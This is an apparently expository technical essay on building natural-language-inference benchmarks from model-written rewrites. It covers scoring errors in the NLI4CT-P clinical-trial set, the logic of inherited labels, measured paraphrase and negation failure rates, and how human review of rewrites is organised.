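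They also found that, given a trial with 21-day treatment cycles, their model accepted a statement that the cycles last 30 days. When they tried the other numbers from 26 to 34, it accepted only 28 and 31. The model seems to have matched cycles to the lengths of months. A test with only one numerical contradiction could easily have missed this.

### The erratum

In a later *Erratum*, Jullien and colleagues reported that their code had computed consistency incorrectly. It had compared the model's answer to each rewrite with the label instead of with the model's answer to the original. The published "consistency" was therefore accuracy on the rewrites that keep their label. For the invented model above, the faulty code would give 1/3 instead of 2/3, because the wrong answer about the rash would not earn a point.

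All 25 scores rose after the correction. A model that gets an original wrong often gets its paraphrase wrong in the same way, and the correct formula counts those pairs as consistent. The size of the change varied enormously:

| Team | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency, faulty | Consistency, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh (GPT-4) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.775 | 0.843 |
| NYCU-NLP | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.809 | 0.886 |
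| Lisbon | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.715 | 0.746 |
| iML | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.518 | 0.846 |
| Concordia | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.392 | 0.958 |

After the correction, the team from Concordia University went from the lowest consistency to the highest. Its model almost certainly answered "entailment" to nearly everything. A model that always gives that answer has a corrected consistency of 1 and a faithfulness of 0, like the always-yes model in the 14-day example. Under the faulty code, its consistency would have been 0.385, the share of label-keeping rewrites whose label is "entailment", which is close to Concordia's 0.392.

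F1 doesn't reveal such a model either. Half of the originals are entailments, so always answering "entailment" gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. (Jullien and colleagues describe their measure as macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two labels and would give only 0.33. Concordia's 0.66 suggests that the leaderboard used the F1 for entailment alone.) Of the three scores in the table, only faithfulness reveals the problem with Concordia's model. On corrected consistency alone, it would be the best system in the competition.

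According to the *Erratum*, the paper's overall conclusions remain unchanged. However, the corrected scores contradict some of its specific findings. The original paper reported that average faithfulness (0.72) was well above average consistency (0.67), but the corrected average consistency is 0.78. It also reported that only one team had reached a consistency of 0.8, but ten teams did under the corrected scores.

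The paper's argument that there is no strict trade-off between consistency and faithfulness also loses most of its support. Jullien and colleagues based it on a rank correlation of 0.71, meaning that teams with high consistency usually had high faithfulness too. With the corrected scores, the correlation is only about 0.1. That still isn't a trade-off, but it fits the idea that some models were consistent mainly because they seldom changed their answer.

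### Does faithfulness have the same problem?

The teams' own figures suggest that the error also affected faithfulness, although the *Erratum* states that it affected only consistency. Guimarães and colleagues counted 151 errors on the roughly 865 rewrites that change the label, so their model answered 82.5% of them correctly, and its official faithfulness score was 0.83. The same calculation for the rewrites that keep the label gives 71.5%, which is exactly the model's faulty consistency score. The code appears to have computed plain accuracy in both cases, without requiring the model to have answered the original correctly.

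Gema and colleagues list faithfulness to four decimal places for more than twenty combinations of model and method, and every value matches a whole number divided by 864, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. GPT-4's 0.9479, for example, is 819/864. With the published formula, the denominator should vary from model to model, because each model gets different originals right.

This hardly matters for a strong model, because it answers most originals correctly anyway, but it matters a great deal for a model that answers "contradiction" too readily. Gema and colleagues trained Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and got a faithfulness of 0.956, higher than GPT-4's, with an F1 of 0.198. A model can easily get scores like these by answering "contradiction" almost every time.

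Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues warned during the competition that a model could raise its faithfulness simply by predicting more contradictions. This possibility also casts doubt on some conclusions about prompting. When Gema and colleagues asked a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to reason step by step, its faithfulness rose from 0.13 to 0.59 and its F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.47. They took this as evidence that reasoning makes answers more faithful, but the model may just have shifted from predicting "entailment" too often to predicting "contradiction" more often.

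In the extreme case, a program answers "contradiction" to every item without reading it. The published formula gives it no faithfulness score, because it gets none of the relevant originals right and there is nothing to average. If the code did compute accuracy, the program's faithfulness score is 1. Its corrected consistency is also 1, because it never changes its answer. According to the competition's website, the average of faithfulness and consistency determines the overall ranking, so in that case the program would have come first, even though its F1 for entailment would be 0.

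Scoring two such programs, one for each constant answer, takes a few minutes and doesn't need a language model. Scoring the one that always answers "entailment" would have exposed the error in the consistency code.

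## When does a rewrite keep or reverse the correct answer?

In NLI4CT-P, every contradiction has the label "contradiction", whether its original was true or false. Elementary logic is enough to show when that label is right. Call the premise P, the original statement S and the rewrite R. The builder knows how P relates to S, because that is the original's label, and asks the generator for a particular relation between R and S. The label of the rewrite is the relation between P and R, and the other two relations don't always settle it:

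| How R relates to S | P makes S true | P makes S false | P leaves S open |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and S are equivalent | R is true | R is false | R is open |
| S implies R, but not the reverse | R is true | Anything is possible | R is true or open |
| R implies S, but not the reverse | Anything is possible | R is false | R is false or open |
| R contradicts S | R is false | Anything is possible | R is false or open |
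| R is the exact negation of S | R is false | R is true | R is open |

A rewrite is weaker than the original statement S if S implies it. For example, "The trial lasts 20 days" implies "The trial lasts less than a month". The weaker claim is true whenever S is true, but it can also be true when S is false, as it would be if the trial lasted 14 days. A stronger rewrite is one that implies S, such as "The trial lasts 20 days, all of them in hospital". It is false whenever S is false, but it can also be false when S is true, for instance if patients spent some of the 20 days at home.

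*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses rules of this kind to test whether a model's answers are consistent. Three sentences form three pairs, each with one of three labels, which makes 27 combinations. The paper's four rules exclude only six of these, and in none of the six does the premise contradict the original. When the original is false and the implication runs only one way, there is one firm result. If the rewrite R implies the original S, and S conflicts with the premise P, then R conflicts with P. Deriving this from the four rules requires adding that contradiction works in both directions.

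If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, but annotators and models don't reliably label pairs that way. Li and colleagues tested a classifier that, after labeling a pair a contradiction, gave the reversed pair an inconsistent label about 60% of the time. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports the same failure in 49 of 495 cases for newer language models, which still did better than the human annotators of an earlier dataset. A builder can therefore use the table to work out what a label should be, but can't assume that labels from people or models will match it.

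### Contradicting a false statement

Take a report of a 14-day trial and an original that wrongly gives 20 days. Each of these rewrites contradicts the original:

| Rewrite | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| It does not last 20 days | True |
| It lasts 14 days | True |
| It lasts a year | False |
| It lasts 14 days and ends with a scan | Open, if the report doesn't mention scans |

A contradiction of a false claim is more likely to be true when there are fewer alternatives. A trial has one correct duration and any number of wrong ones, so a generator that replaces one wrong number with another will usually produce a second false statement. Many other claims have only two possible values, so contradicting a false one usually produces a true one. For example, a patient is either eligible or excluded, and one trial has either more or fewer participants than another, leaving ties aside.

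### The model answers in the NLI4CT-P prompts

Jullien and colleagues gave ChatGPT prompts containing worked examples with an "ideal output". In two of the three paraphrase examples, the ideal output isn't equivalent to the original.

In one example, the original statement is that the primary trial doesn't specify an age range, and the paraphrase is that patients aged 30 to 60 can be eligible. Those patients could be eligible for a trial with no age range, but also for one open to people aged 18 to 75. If the report gives a range of 18 to 75, the original is false and the paraphrase is true, but the paraphrase still has the original's label, "contradiction".

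In the other example, the original excludes bedridden patients who had an organ transplant within the last month. The paraphrase excludes patients who had a liver transplant in the last week and have an ECOG score of 4, which means they are fully disabled and confined to a bed or chair. This again covers only some of the original's cases. If a report lists a transplant in the past two weeks as the only reason for exclusion, a bedridden patient whose transplant was three weeks ago could join, so the original is false but the paraphrase is true.

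Both paraphrases keep the correct answer when the original is true, because the general claim implies the specific one. If ChatGPT imitated them, the resulting wrong labels would be among the 750 test paraphrases of false originals.

The contradiction prompt has a worse problem, because some of its ideal outputs can make a false statement true. One changes a statement that certain women are eligible for the primary trial to say that they are excluded. This is practically the exact negation, so if the original is false, the rewrite is true. Another starts from a statement that the primary trial excludes a transplant patient and the secondary trial may accept them, and swaps the two trials. If the original was false because it had the trials reversed, the swap corrects it.

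Jullien and colleagues write that these rewrites directly contradict the original and are "therefore always labelled as contradictions". That conclusion follows only when the original is true.

One numerical contradiction in the prompts changes a 5% reduction in the percentage of cells with a certain protein into a 105% reduction. A percentage of cells can't fall by more than 100%, so the rewrite is false whatever the report contains. Of all the examples in the prompts, this one has the label least likely to be wrong, but it is nearly useless as a test because a model can reject it without reading the report.

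### How many labels are at risk?

Verma and Raithel count 250 false statements among the 500 originals in the test set, which agrees with the total of 1,841 entailments that Gema and colleagues report for the full test set. Each original has three ordinary contradictions, so 750 contradictions come from false originals.

About 864 rewrites change the label. Of these, 750 are ordinary contradictions of true originals, so about 114 are numerical contradictions of true originals. The other 162 or so of the 276 numerical contradictions have false originals. Including the ordinary contradictions of false originals, about 912 labels rest on an invalid inference.

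Logic doesn't guarantee these labels, but most of them may still be right. A label is right if ChatGPT happened to write another false statement, or if a reviewer compared the rewrite with the trial report and fixed it. Comparing the rewrite only with the original statement isn't enough, because "excluded" does contradict "eligible". Jullien and colleagues don't say which comparison their reviewers made.

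The error counts from Guimarães and colleagues, the Lisbon team, are mildly reassuring. Their model got 151 of the 864 contradictions of true originals wrong (17%). Subtracting these from its errors on all contradictions leaves about 166 errors on the 912 contradictions of false originals (18%). If a large share of the 912 were actually true, a model that judged statements accurately against the reports would have accepted them and been marked wrong, so the second rate should be clearly higher. But a model that rejects almost any change of wording would also have two similar error rates, and the UniBuc team found this tendency in its own model. Someone would have to check the 912 statements against their reports to find out how many are true.

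The labelling rule also makes the test set unbalanced. According to *SEME at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), half of the training and development statements are entailments, but two thirds of the test items are contradictions. People could have added some entailments by writing contradictions that correct false originals and labelling them as entailments.

A rewrite's label inherits any mistake in the original's label, even when the inference from one to the other is valid. If experts wrongly marked an original as true, its three paraphrases and three statements with definitions also get the wrong label, and perhaps its contradictions do too. For *NLI4CT* (2023), the paper on the older set, three volunteers relabelled 100 test statements and matched the official labels 85% of the time on average. Their kappa was 0.83, which seems to measure agreement among the volunteers. If so, they agreed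 with one another on roughly 92% of the statements, more often than they agreed with the official labels. They therefore tended to disagree with the official labels on the same statements, either because the same reports misled all of them or because the official labels were wrong.

### Contradictions that count towards consistency

The consistency formula is based on matching labels rather than meaning, so it includes all 912 contradictions of false originals. These make up 22% of its 4,136 pairs.

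In the earlier example, the trial lasts 14 days and the original statement gives 20 days. A model that wrongly accepts "20 days" and rightly rejects "a year" scores zero on that pair, although the two statements differ and there is good reason to judge them differently. If the rewrite is "It does not last 20 days" and is labeled "contradiction", a model that judges both statements correctly also scores zero, and one that rejects both gets the point.

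Guimarães and colleagues report that the two groups make up 82.7% and 27.3% of the rewrites, which adds up to 110%. The second figure should almost certainly be 17.3%, since 864 is 17.3% of 5,000. If the formula selected pairs by the kind of rewrite instead, consistency would cover the 3,224 pairs that are paraphrases, numerical paraphrases or added definitions.

### What counts as a contradiction?

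The table relies on a precise meaning of "contradicts". In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) describe a strict definition, under which two sentences contradict each other if no possible situation makes both true. They prefer a looser definition, under which the sentences only have to be extremely unlikely to be true together, because it is closer to how people judge contradictions. They count "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" as a contradiction, even though each could have sold the other a boat.

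The looser definition is sensible for finding conflicting news reports, but it makes label inheritance unreliable, even when the original is true. If the premise is that Sally and John sold each other their boats, the first sentence is true. The second sentence loosely contradicts the first, so the rule labels it "contradiction", but the premise makes it true as well. $\Pr(R \mid S)$ can be tiny while $\Pr(R \mid S, P)$ is 1, because the premise may describe the unusual case in which both sentences are true.

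Clinical trials often produce statements that look incompatible but are both true, because many trials have several arms (groups of patients who get different treatments). For example, "Patients take 20 mg a day" and "Patients take 40 mg a day" can both be true if the report describes one arm on each dose. ChatGPT was given only the statement, so it could not check whether the trial had other arms.

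For de Marneffe and colleagues, sentences must also be about the same event to contradict each other. Pluto's moon and the moon Titan can have different diameters without contradiction. But a sentence that places President Kennedy's assassination in Texas contradicts one that places it in Washington, since it happened only once. With less famous events, readers often can't tell whether two sentences describe the same one. De Marneffe and colleagues have annotators assume that matching phrases refer to the same thing unless something suggests otherwise. Under the guidelines in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), written for Hebrew sentence pairs, annotators may not guess, and they label a pair neutral if the premise contains several things a phrase could refer to. A statement about "the dose" in a two-arm trial could get a different label under each set of guidelines,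 even if no annotator makes a mistake.

Numbers cause a similar problem. Suppose three patients had a rash. "Two patients had a rash" is then false if it means exactly two and true if it means at least two. Most readers would take it to mean exactly two, but that reading depends partly on conversational habit. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) distinguishes between entailments that follow directly from the wording and those that need a further step, such as using world knowledge or understanding what speakers usually leave unsaid. Reviewers who disagree about whether to take that step will label the same numerical rewrite differently.

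One ideal output in the numerical paraphrase prompt rounds "2/73" of the participants to "2.74%". The exact value is 2.7397…%, so the rounding is harmless. But the percentage leaves out the number of people. If the report gives 4 out of 146, a reader who takes "2/73" as a count will find the original false and the paraphrase true. Conversions that add digits can also make the paraphrase more precise than the report supports, since a report that gives 2.7% doesn't establish 2.74%. A builder can settle these cases with a written tolerance, but reviewers need it before they start, or each will apply a different one.

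### Statements that the premise doesn't settle

NLI4CT-P's two labels don't cover statements that the report neither supports nor contradicts. A builder could define "contradiction" as "not supported by the report", but then an exact negation would no longer always reverse the label. If a report doesn't mention smoking, it supports neither "Some patients smoked" nor "No patient smoked". Both would get the label "contradiction", although one of them must be true.

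A later benchmark by the same researchers, presented in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025), has a neutral label and defines contradiction strictly. Yet its template for causal claims gives the label "contradiction" to a statement such as "The treatment was effective" when the report has results for only one group of patients. Without a comparison group, those results don't prove that the treatment worked or show that it failed, so the label should be neutral by the paper's own definition.

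In one causal item, the premise is that 40% of wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with silver sulfadiazine, and the statement is that the drug speeds up healing. Jullien and colleagues describe a model's answer of "neutral" as correct, but an answer key that follows the template would mark it wrong. The models averaged 49% on the causal items, and some of the answers counted as errors may have been "neutral" answers that the definition supports.

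Adding a neutral label doesn't end the disputes, either. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) points out that the neutral category combines different cases, such as unrelated sentences and statements that are merely more specific than the premise, and that annotators agree less often on neutral pairs than on the others. The Hebrew guidelines add a fourth label, "incoherent", for sentences too badly formed to judge. This label would be useful for model-written rewrites, because without it a reviewer has to guess what a garbled rewrite means and label it based on that guess.

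### Telling mistakes from disagreement

When reviewers give different labels, a builder needs to know whether someone made a mistake or the item has more than one defensible answer, and counting votes doesn't show which. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls vote counting "entailment by democracy" and argues that it suits the study of everyday language but gives no basis for judging an inference correct.

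In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators reconsider their own reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 premise–statement pairs. They could give a pair more than one label, but had to write a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense. A label counts as an error if no annotator who gave it still accepts their own explanation.

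In one pair, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral, because the premise doesn't give a highest price. One chose entailment and one chose contradiction, but both later rejected their own explanations, so neutral was the only label left.

Across the 500 pairs, the annotators had given 878 distinct labels, and 749 remained, so about 15% were errors by this definition. The remaining labels average 1.5 per pair, which is probably higher than for ordinary data because Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. But the result shows that careful people can still disagree after reconsidering their reasons.

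Because the definition relies on annotators' judgments of their own explanations, it can keep a label whose annotator stubbornly defends a bad explanation and remove a good label whose annotator gives way too easily. Judging by the other annotators' approval instead leaves 642 labels, or 1.28 per pair, but this test isn't simply stricter. In the preprint example, two annotators accepted the explanation for "contradiction" that its own author had rejected.

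Originals that keep two labels after such a review are a poor starting point for rewrites. If one careful reader takes the original as true and another takes it as false, they will disagree about a paraphrase too. A contradiction is worse, because the first reader can infer that it is false, while the second has to check the premise again to label it. Screening the originals also takes less time than screening every rewrite. The two rounds took each of Weber-Genzel and colleagues' four annotators about 41 hours, or nearly 20 minutes per pair for all four combined. At that rate, the 500 originals in the NLI4CT-P test set would take about 160 hours and the 5,000 rewrites about 1,600, and trial reports take longer to read than the short passages in that study.

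## How often do model-written rewrites miss the intended meaning?

An inherited label can be wrong if the rewrite misses the intended meaning. Published rates of such failures range from zero to two thirds. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as a failure.

### No failures in 2023

Cegin and colleagues reported the lowest rate of paraphrases that missed the intended meaning. They started with requests to a bank, using three sentences for each of ten intents, or purposes, such as finding out the opening hours. In May 2023 they asked gpt-3.5-turbo for five paraphrases 13 times per sentence, for a total of 1,950 paraphrases per round, and ran three rounds. In a second version, they also banned words that were overrepresented in earlier paraphrases from the last two rounds.

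The ban raised the number of distinct words in ChatGPT's paraphrases by more than a third, to 1,656. Human workers under the same kind of ban used 1,487. The ban didn't make ChatGPT's sentence structures more varied. Cegin and colleagues measured structure by tree edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into another's. ChatGPT averaged 19.0 without the ban and 18.4 with it, while the human workers averaged 13.7 and 15.5. ChatGPT also used a banned word in 9% of its outputs when three words were banned, and in 17% when six were. The study's ChatGPT paraphrases, about 36,000 in all, cost roughly $3.

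One of the researchers compared the paraphrases with their starting sentences, discussed the borderline cases with the others, and found that every paraphrase was valid. A lenient standard probably explains part of this result. One paraphrase for the "hours" intent was "At what moment do the bank employees arrive to commence their workday?" Cegin and colleagues list it among the roughly 5% of paraphrases they found odd in style. Staff usually arrive before the doors open, so this is a different question with a different answer. It still belongs under "hours", which is enough for a dataset for sorting requests. In a reading test with a passage about opening times, the answer carried over from the original question could be wrong.

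Falcon-40B, a leading open model at the time, did much worse on the same task. After removing duplicates and outputs with banned words, the researchers rejected 23% of its paraphrases under the plain instructions and 27% under the instructions that banned certain words. Some outputs weren't paraphrases, such as a response to a question about when the bank opens that was itself a question about which bank was meant.

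### Five rules and three ways to fail

*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) sets a much stricter standard. Its method, AUGMENT, gives a language model one linguistic rule at a time: change only the prepositions, replace adjectives and verbs with synonyms, switch between active and passive voice, make the style formal, or convert the text to African American English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 could each return up to five paraphrases of a text, ranked from best to worst. The texts were short scenes, such as two people interviewing for the same engineering job, from BBQ, an evaluation set for social bias.

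Annotators judged 4,452 paraphrases. A paraphrase was valid only if it followed the rule without other edits, kept the meaning and sounded natural. Two annotators gave verdicts and a third broke ties.

The published error percentages are easy to misread. For GPT-4o's changes of voice, they are 57% for breaking the rule, 12% for sounding unnatural and 31% for changing the meaning. These add up to 100%, as they do for every other rule and both models, so they are shares of the failed paraphrases and not of all paraphrases. Since 67% of GPT-4o's voice changes failed, those that failed on meaning make up 31% of 67%, or about 21% of the total. The same conversion for the other rules gives:

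| Rule | GPT-4o: failed | GPT-4o: failed on meaning | DeepSeek: failed | DeepSeek: failed on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 18% | 2% | 35% | 2% |
| Synonyms | 23% | 9% | 38% | 20% |
| Active/passive voice | 67% | 21% | 62% | 11% |
| Formal style | 8% | 2% | 11% | 4% |
| African American English | 28% | 0% | 24% | 1% |

The columns on meaning matter most for labels, because a rewrite can break a rule without changing the correct answer. For example, DeepSeek changed "within 30 minutes" to "within the span of 30 minutes". This breaks the preposition rule because it adds a noun, but any sensible question would still have the same answer.

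The meaning columns could still be too low or too high as estimates of wrong labels. The shares add up to 100%, so each failed paraphrase seems to have only one recorded fault, and a paraphrase that both broke the rule and changed the meaning may count only as breaking the rule. The columns could be too high because many changes of meaning don't affect the answer. In one scene, two friends are "interested" in becoming a family's roommate, and DeepSeek changed this to "fascinated". A question about which friend moved in would still have the same answer.

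The number of paraphrases per text also affects the failure rate. GPT-4o returned an average of 1.2 preposition paraphrases per text and DeepSeek 3.3, so DeepSeek's higher failure rate may come partly from weaker paraphrases further down its list. For synonyms, each model produced at least one valid paraphrase for at least 97% of texts. A dataset builder who needs only one paraphrase per text can therefore tolerate a high failure rate, provided someone can identify a valid one.

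### Why disagreement makes the rates uncertain

The two annotators' verdicts on GPT-4o's paraphrases had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 for prepositions and 0.79 for formal style, but only 0.23 for synonyms. For DeepSeek's paraphrases, the values were 0.92, 0.75 and 0.16.

Suppose each annotator rejected 23.3% of GPT-4o's synonym paraphrases, the same share as in the final result. Chance agreement $P_e$ is then 0.643, and rearranging the formula for kappa gives the observed agreement:

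$$P_o = P_e + \kappa(1 - P_e) = 0.643 + 0.225 \times 0.357 \approx 0.72$$

The two annotators would have disagreed on 28% of the paraphrases, more than the 23% that failed. Both would have rejected 9%, and at least one would have rejected 37%. The published failure rate lies between these two figures because it depends on how the third annotator settled the disagreements. The same calculation gives a range of 14% to 21% for GPT-4o's preposition paraphrases and 18% to 57% for DeepSeek's synonyms.

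Judging more paraphrases wouldn't narrow these ranges, because the annotators disagree about what counts as a failure. Most of their disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural, which is partly a matter of taste, and two of the three annotators weren't native English speakers. The rates for meaning alone may therefore be more reliable than the kappas suggest. But the annotators also disagreed about a paraphrase that said two people had "avoided" a lot of work when the original said they had "missed" it. "Avoided" hints at laziness, which could change which answer a model picks in an evaluation set about stereotypes.

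None of the annotators had formal expertise in African American English, so the near-zero rates of meaning errors for that rule are weak evidence.

### What the automatic filters catch

Chataigner and colleagues also built filters to replace the annotators. A filter keeps a paraphrase only if it passes three tests:

- Its similarity to the original is above 0.75, according to a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them.
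- A small language model finds it at most about 2.5 times as surprising as the original (twice, for formal style).
- It passes a check specific to the rule, such as whether the changed words are prepositions.

They report F1 scores from 54 for voice changes to 91 for formal style. To show what filtering adds, the first column below combines the two generators' validity rates, weighted by how many paraphrases each wrote:

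| Rule | Valid before filtering | Valid after filtering (precision) | Valid ones kept (recall) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 70% | 89% | 91% | 90 |
| Synonyms | 70% | 67% | 91% | 77 |
| Active/passive voice | 37% | 43% | 72% | 54 |
| Formal style | 90% | 93% | 90% | 91 |
| African American English | 75% | 83% | 76% | 79 |

The preposition filter is clearly useful, since it removes most of the bad paraphrases and few of the good ones. The formal-style filter has the highest F1 but achieves very little, because nine in ten paraphrases were already valid and keeping them all would give an F1 of about 95. The voice-change filter has an F1 of about 54, the same as keeping every paraphrase would give. The synonym filter does not improve the set of paraphrases.

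The filters also let through some obvious errors. One accepted "the family for young kids" in place of "the family with young kids", and another accepted "discussing with an engineering hopeful" as a description of two people interviewing a job candidate. Chataigner and colleagues chose the cut-offs that best matched the human verdicts, so the filters may do worse on new data.

### Labelling a text and writing one

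Jullien and colleagues support using ChatGPT for NLI4CT-P by citing *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023). In that study, gpt-3.5-turbo labelled 6,183 tweets and news articles, for example by deciding whether a tweet was about content moderation. It was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on average and cost about a thirtieth as much.

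When ChatGPT had to decide whether a text was relevant to a topic, its accuracy ranged from 59% to 83%. Accuracy here means agreement with trained annotators, measured only on texts where two of them agreed, which leaves out many of the hardest cases. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed with each other far more often, on 91% to 97% of texts depending on the temperature, but they could both give the same wrong label.

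More importantly, ChatGPT didn't write any of the texts. A labeller finds the right label for a given text, while a generator writes a text to fit a given label. Writing is sometimes easier, because the generator can choose an obvious case, such as contradicting "14 days" with "an entire year". But it can also change details it wasn't asked to change, which a labeller can't do.

Meier and colleagues tested how well a 2023 version of ChatGPT wrote and recognised paraphrases. It changed the meaning in roughly 7% of its 500 attempts to write one, an estimate based on the share of failures they attributed to meaning. They then gave ChatGPT the same instructions as the human annotators and asked it whether each pair was a paraphrase. Its answers matched the annotators' only 54% of the time, and always answering "yes" would probably have done much better. ChatGPT was apparently far better at writing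 paraphrases than at recognising them, so its accuracy at one task is a poor guide to its accuracy at the other.

None of this supports the contradictions in NLI4CT-P. Gilardi and colleagues tested labelling, and Cegin and colleagues tested paraphrases of short, everyday requests.

### Contradictions and negations

Fewer studies report human-judged failure rates for rewrites meant to change the meaning. The closest figures so far come from Thorat and colleagues, who found that 6% to 10% of otherwise controlled edits by Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo failed to introduce the requested error. Gill and colleagues' more intricate edits failed more often.

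*Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) is a multiple-choice test in which a model has to pick the exact negation of a sentence. Lee and colleagues wrote the negations by hand because language models often negated only part of the sentence, but they don't report a rate. The exact negation of "He passed the test and received an award" is that he did not pass or did not receive an award. A model might write "He passed the test and did not receive an award." This contradicts the original but isn't its exact negation, because both sentences are false if he failed the test. Someone who negates false statements to produce true ones would then label the model's sentence true when it is false.

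GPT-4o wrote the contradictions and paraphrases that serve as wrong options in the test. After a second researcher checked each item, the team edited 117 of the 1,102 items with GPT-4o's options (11%). For the hand-written negations, they edited 34 of 1,102 (3%). They also discussed 409 items with GPT-4o's options at a meeting, compared with 126 for the negations.

The 11% combines contradictions with paraphrases, and some of the edits may have enforced other guidelines, such as the ban on explicit negation in contradictions. The researchers may also have corrected some drafts before the check, so the figure isn't a failure rate for GPT-4o. The comparison still suggests that GPT-4o's options needed more editing than the researchers' own, even though negations are harder to write.

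The prompt may have caused some of the errors. One of its example answers gives "Some people are dying" as a contradiction of "All people are dying". If all people are dying, then some people are, so the example breaks the prompt's own requirement that the two sentences cannot both be true.

So and colleagues also tried using double negatives to paraphrase sentences, but dropped the idea because the results didn't keep the exact meaning. For example, "honoured to meet" became "not unhappy to meet".

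Edits made by a program can also miss the intended meaning. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to insert "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions. GPT-5.6 Luna then rejected 17% of the 126,756 resulting questions, mostly because the negation didn't apply to the whole original question. Of the rejections for that reason, 84% involved "never", which adds the idea of time, as in "What is never the capital of India?"

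Three of the researchers checked 240 of these questions. All three agreed that the negation covered the whole question in 174 cases and that it did not in 11, and they split on the other 55. The failure rate is therefore 5% if all three have to object and 28% if one objection is enough.

### Have newer models improved?

The human-judged rates for paraphrases that lost the meaning are, in rough order of the generators' release:

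| Generator | What it rewrote | Who judged | Lost the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | Bank requests | One researcher | 0% |
| Falcon-40B (2023) | Bank requests | The same team | 23–27%, including replies |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | Sentences, with one requested change | One person per paraphrase | About 7% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Scenes, under five rules | Two people and a tiebreaker | 0–21% |
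| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | Template-made questions | Manual check of 50 | 38% |
| Qwen3 4B (2025) | Template-made questions | Manual check of 50 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | Scenes, under five rules | Two people and a tiebreaker | 1–20% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (2025) | Template-made questions | Manual check of 50 | 4% |

A bank request contains one or two details that a model can get wrong, while a BBQ scene may contain a dozen, and a rule such as "change the voice" forces awkward edits. The results therefore don't show that paraphrasing got worse between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Chataigner and colleagues describe no errors like Falcon's replies, so the crudest failures have probably become rarer. But nobody seems to have given old and new models the same texts and had the same people judge the results.

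The leading models of 2026 are much more capable than any in the table and probably write better rewrites, but good human-judged error rates for them are hard to find, partly because people who build evaluation sets still use older models to write the rewrites. For example, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on paraphrases written by GPT-4o. It reports that 99.8% of the rewrites checked kept all the crucial information, but this figure seems to describe mainly typos and other small changes to words.

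Another reason is that models now do much of the judging. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) used gpt-5.4 to rate 50 rewrites of each type on a five-point scale. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), two models judged the same 250 paraphrases written by Claude. GPT-4.1 rejected 2.4% of them and Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 8.0%, so the measured failure rate depended heavily on the judge.

Human checks of model-written rewrites can use very small samples. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) uses Claude, GPT and Gemini models to paraphrase the answer choices of multiple-choice tests, and includes a human check of 20 paraphrases per language. If a generator's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent rewrites is $(1-p)^n$. A generator that fails 14% of the time therefore has about a 5% chance of producing 20 rewrites with no failures. Ruling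 out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 rewrites with no failures.

The gap is widest for contradictions and negations. The newest model used to write contradictions in these human-checked studies is GPT-4o, from 2024. Some indirect evidence suggests that negation remains difficult. Yoon and colleagues negated questions that models had answered correctly, and found that GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 40% of the time. But "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, and a model that answers "Madrid" may have treated the "not" as a mistake. A model could therefore fail this test and still write correct negations.

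## How is human review organised, and what does it catch?

Jullien and colleagues don't say what the people who corrected NLI4CT-P's rewrites saw or how they worked. Builders of other evaluation sets have documented their reviews much better. Those reviews differ in what reviewers see, what they may do with a bad item, and what they must record.

| Arrangement | The reviewer sees | The reviewer's task | What can go wrong |
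|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | The rewrite and its intended label | Answer yes or no | The reviewer agrees too readily |
| Edit | The rewrite and its intended label | Repair the text | The repair adds a fault or makes the item too easy |
| Label afresh | The premise and the rewrite, but not the intended label | Choose a label | Two reviewers choose different labels |
| Return with reasons | The rewrite and the guidelines | Explain the fault so that the generator can try again | The new version has a new fault |

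Many projects combine two or more of these.

### Small edits of a verified text

Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, built SummEdits, an evaluation set that tests whether a model notices when a summary misstates a document. It covers ten kinds of text, including news, US bills, scenes from Shakespeare and sales calls. The procedure is:

1. An annotator reads a document and one summary of it, called the seed. If the seed contains a factual error or is badly written, the annotator rejects it.
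2. GPT-3.5 writes many small edits of each remaining seed. Some change the meaning and some don't.
3. The same annotator labels each edit as consistent with the document, inconsistent with it, or borderline. "Borderline" covers edits that are unclear or open to interpretation.
4. The builders remove the borderline edits.

In one seed, European Commission employees are "forced" to delete TikTok from their work devices. Changing "forced" to "instructed" produces a consistent edit, while changing it to "not required" produces an inconsistent one.

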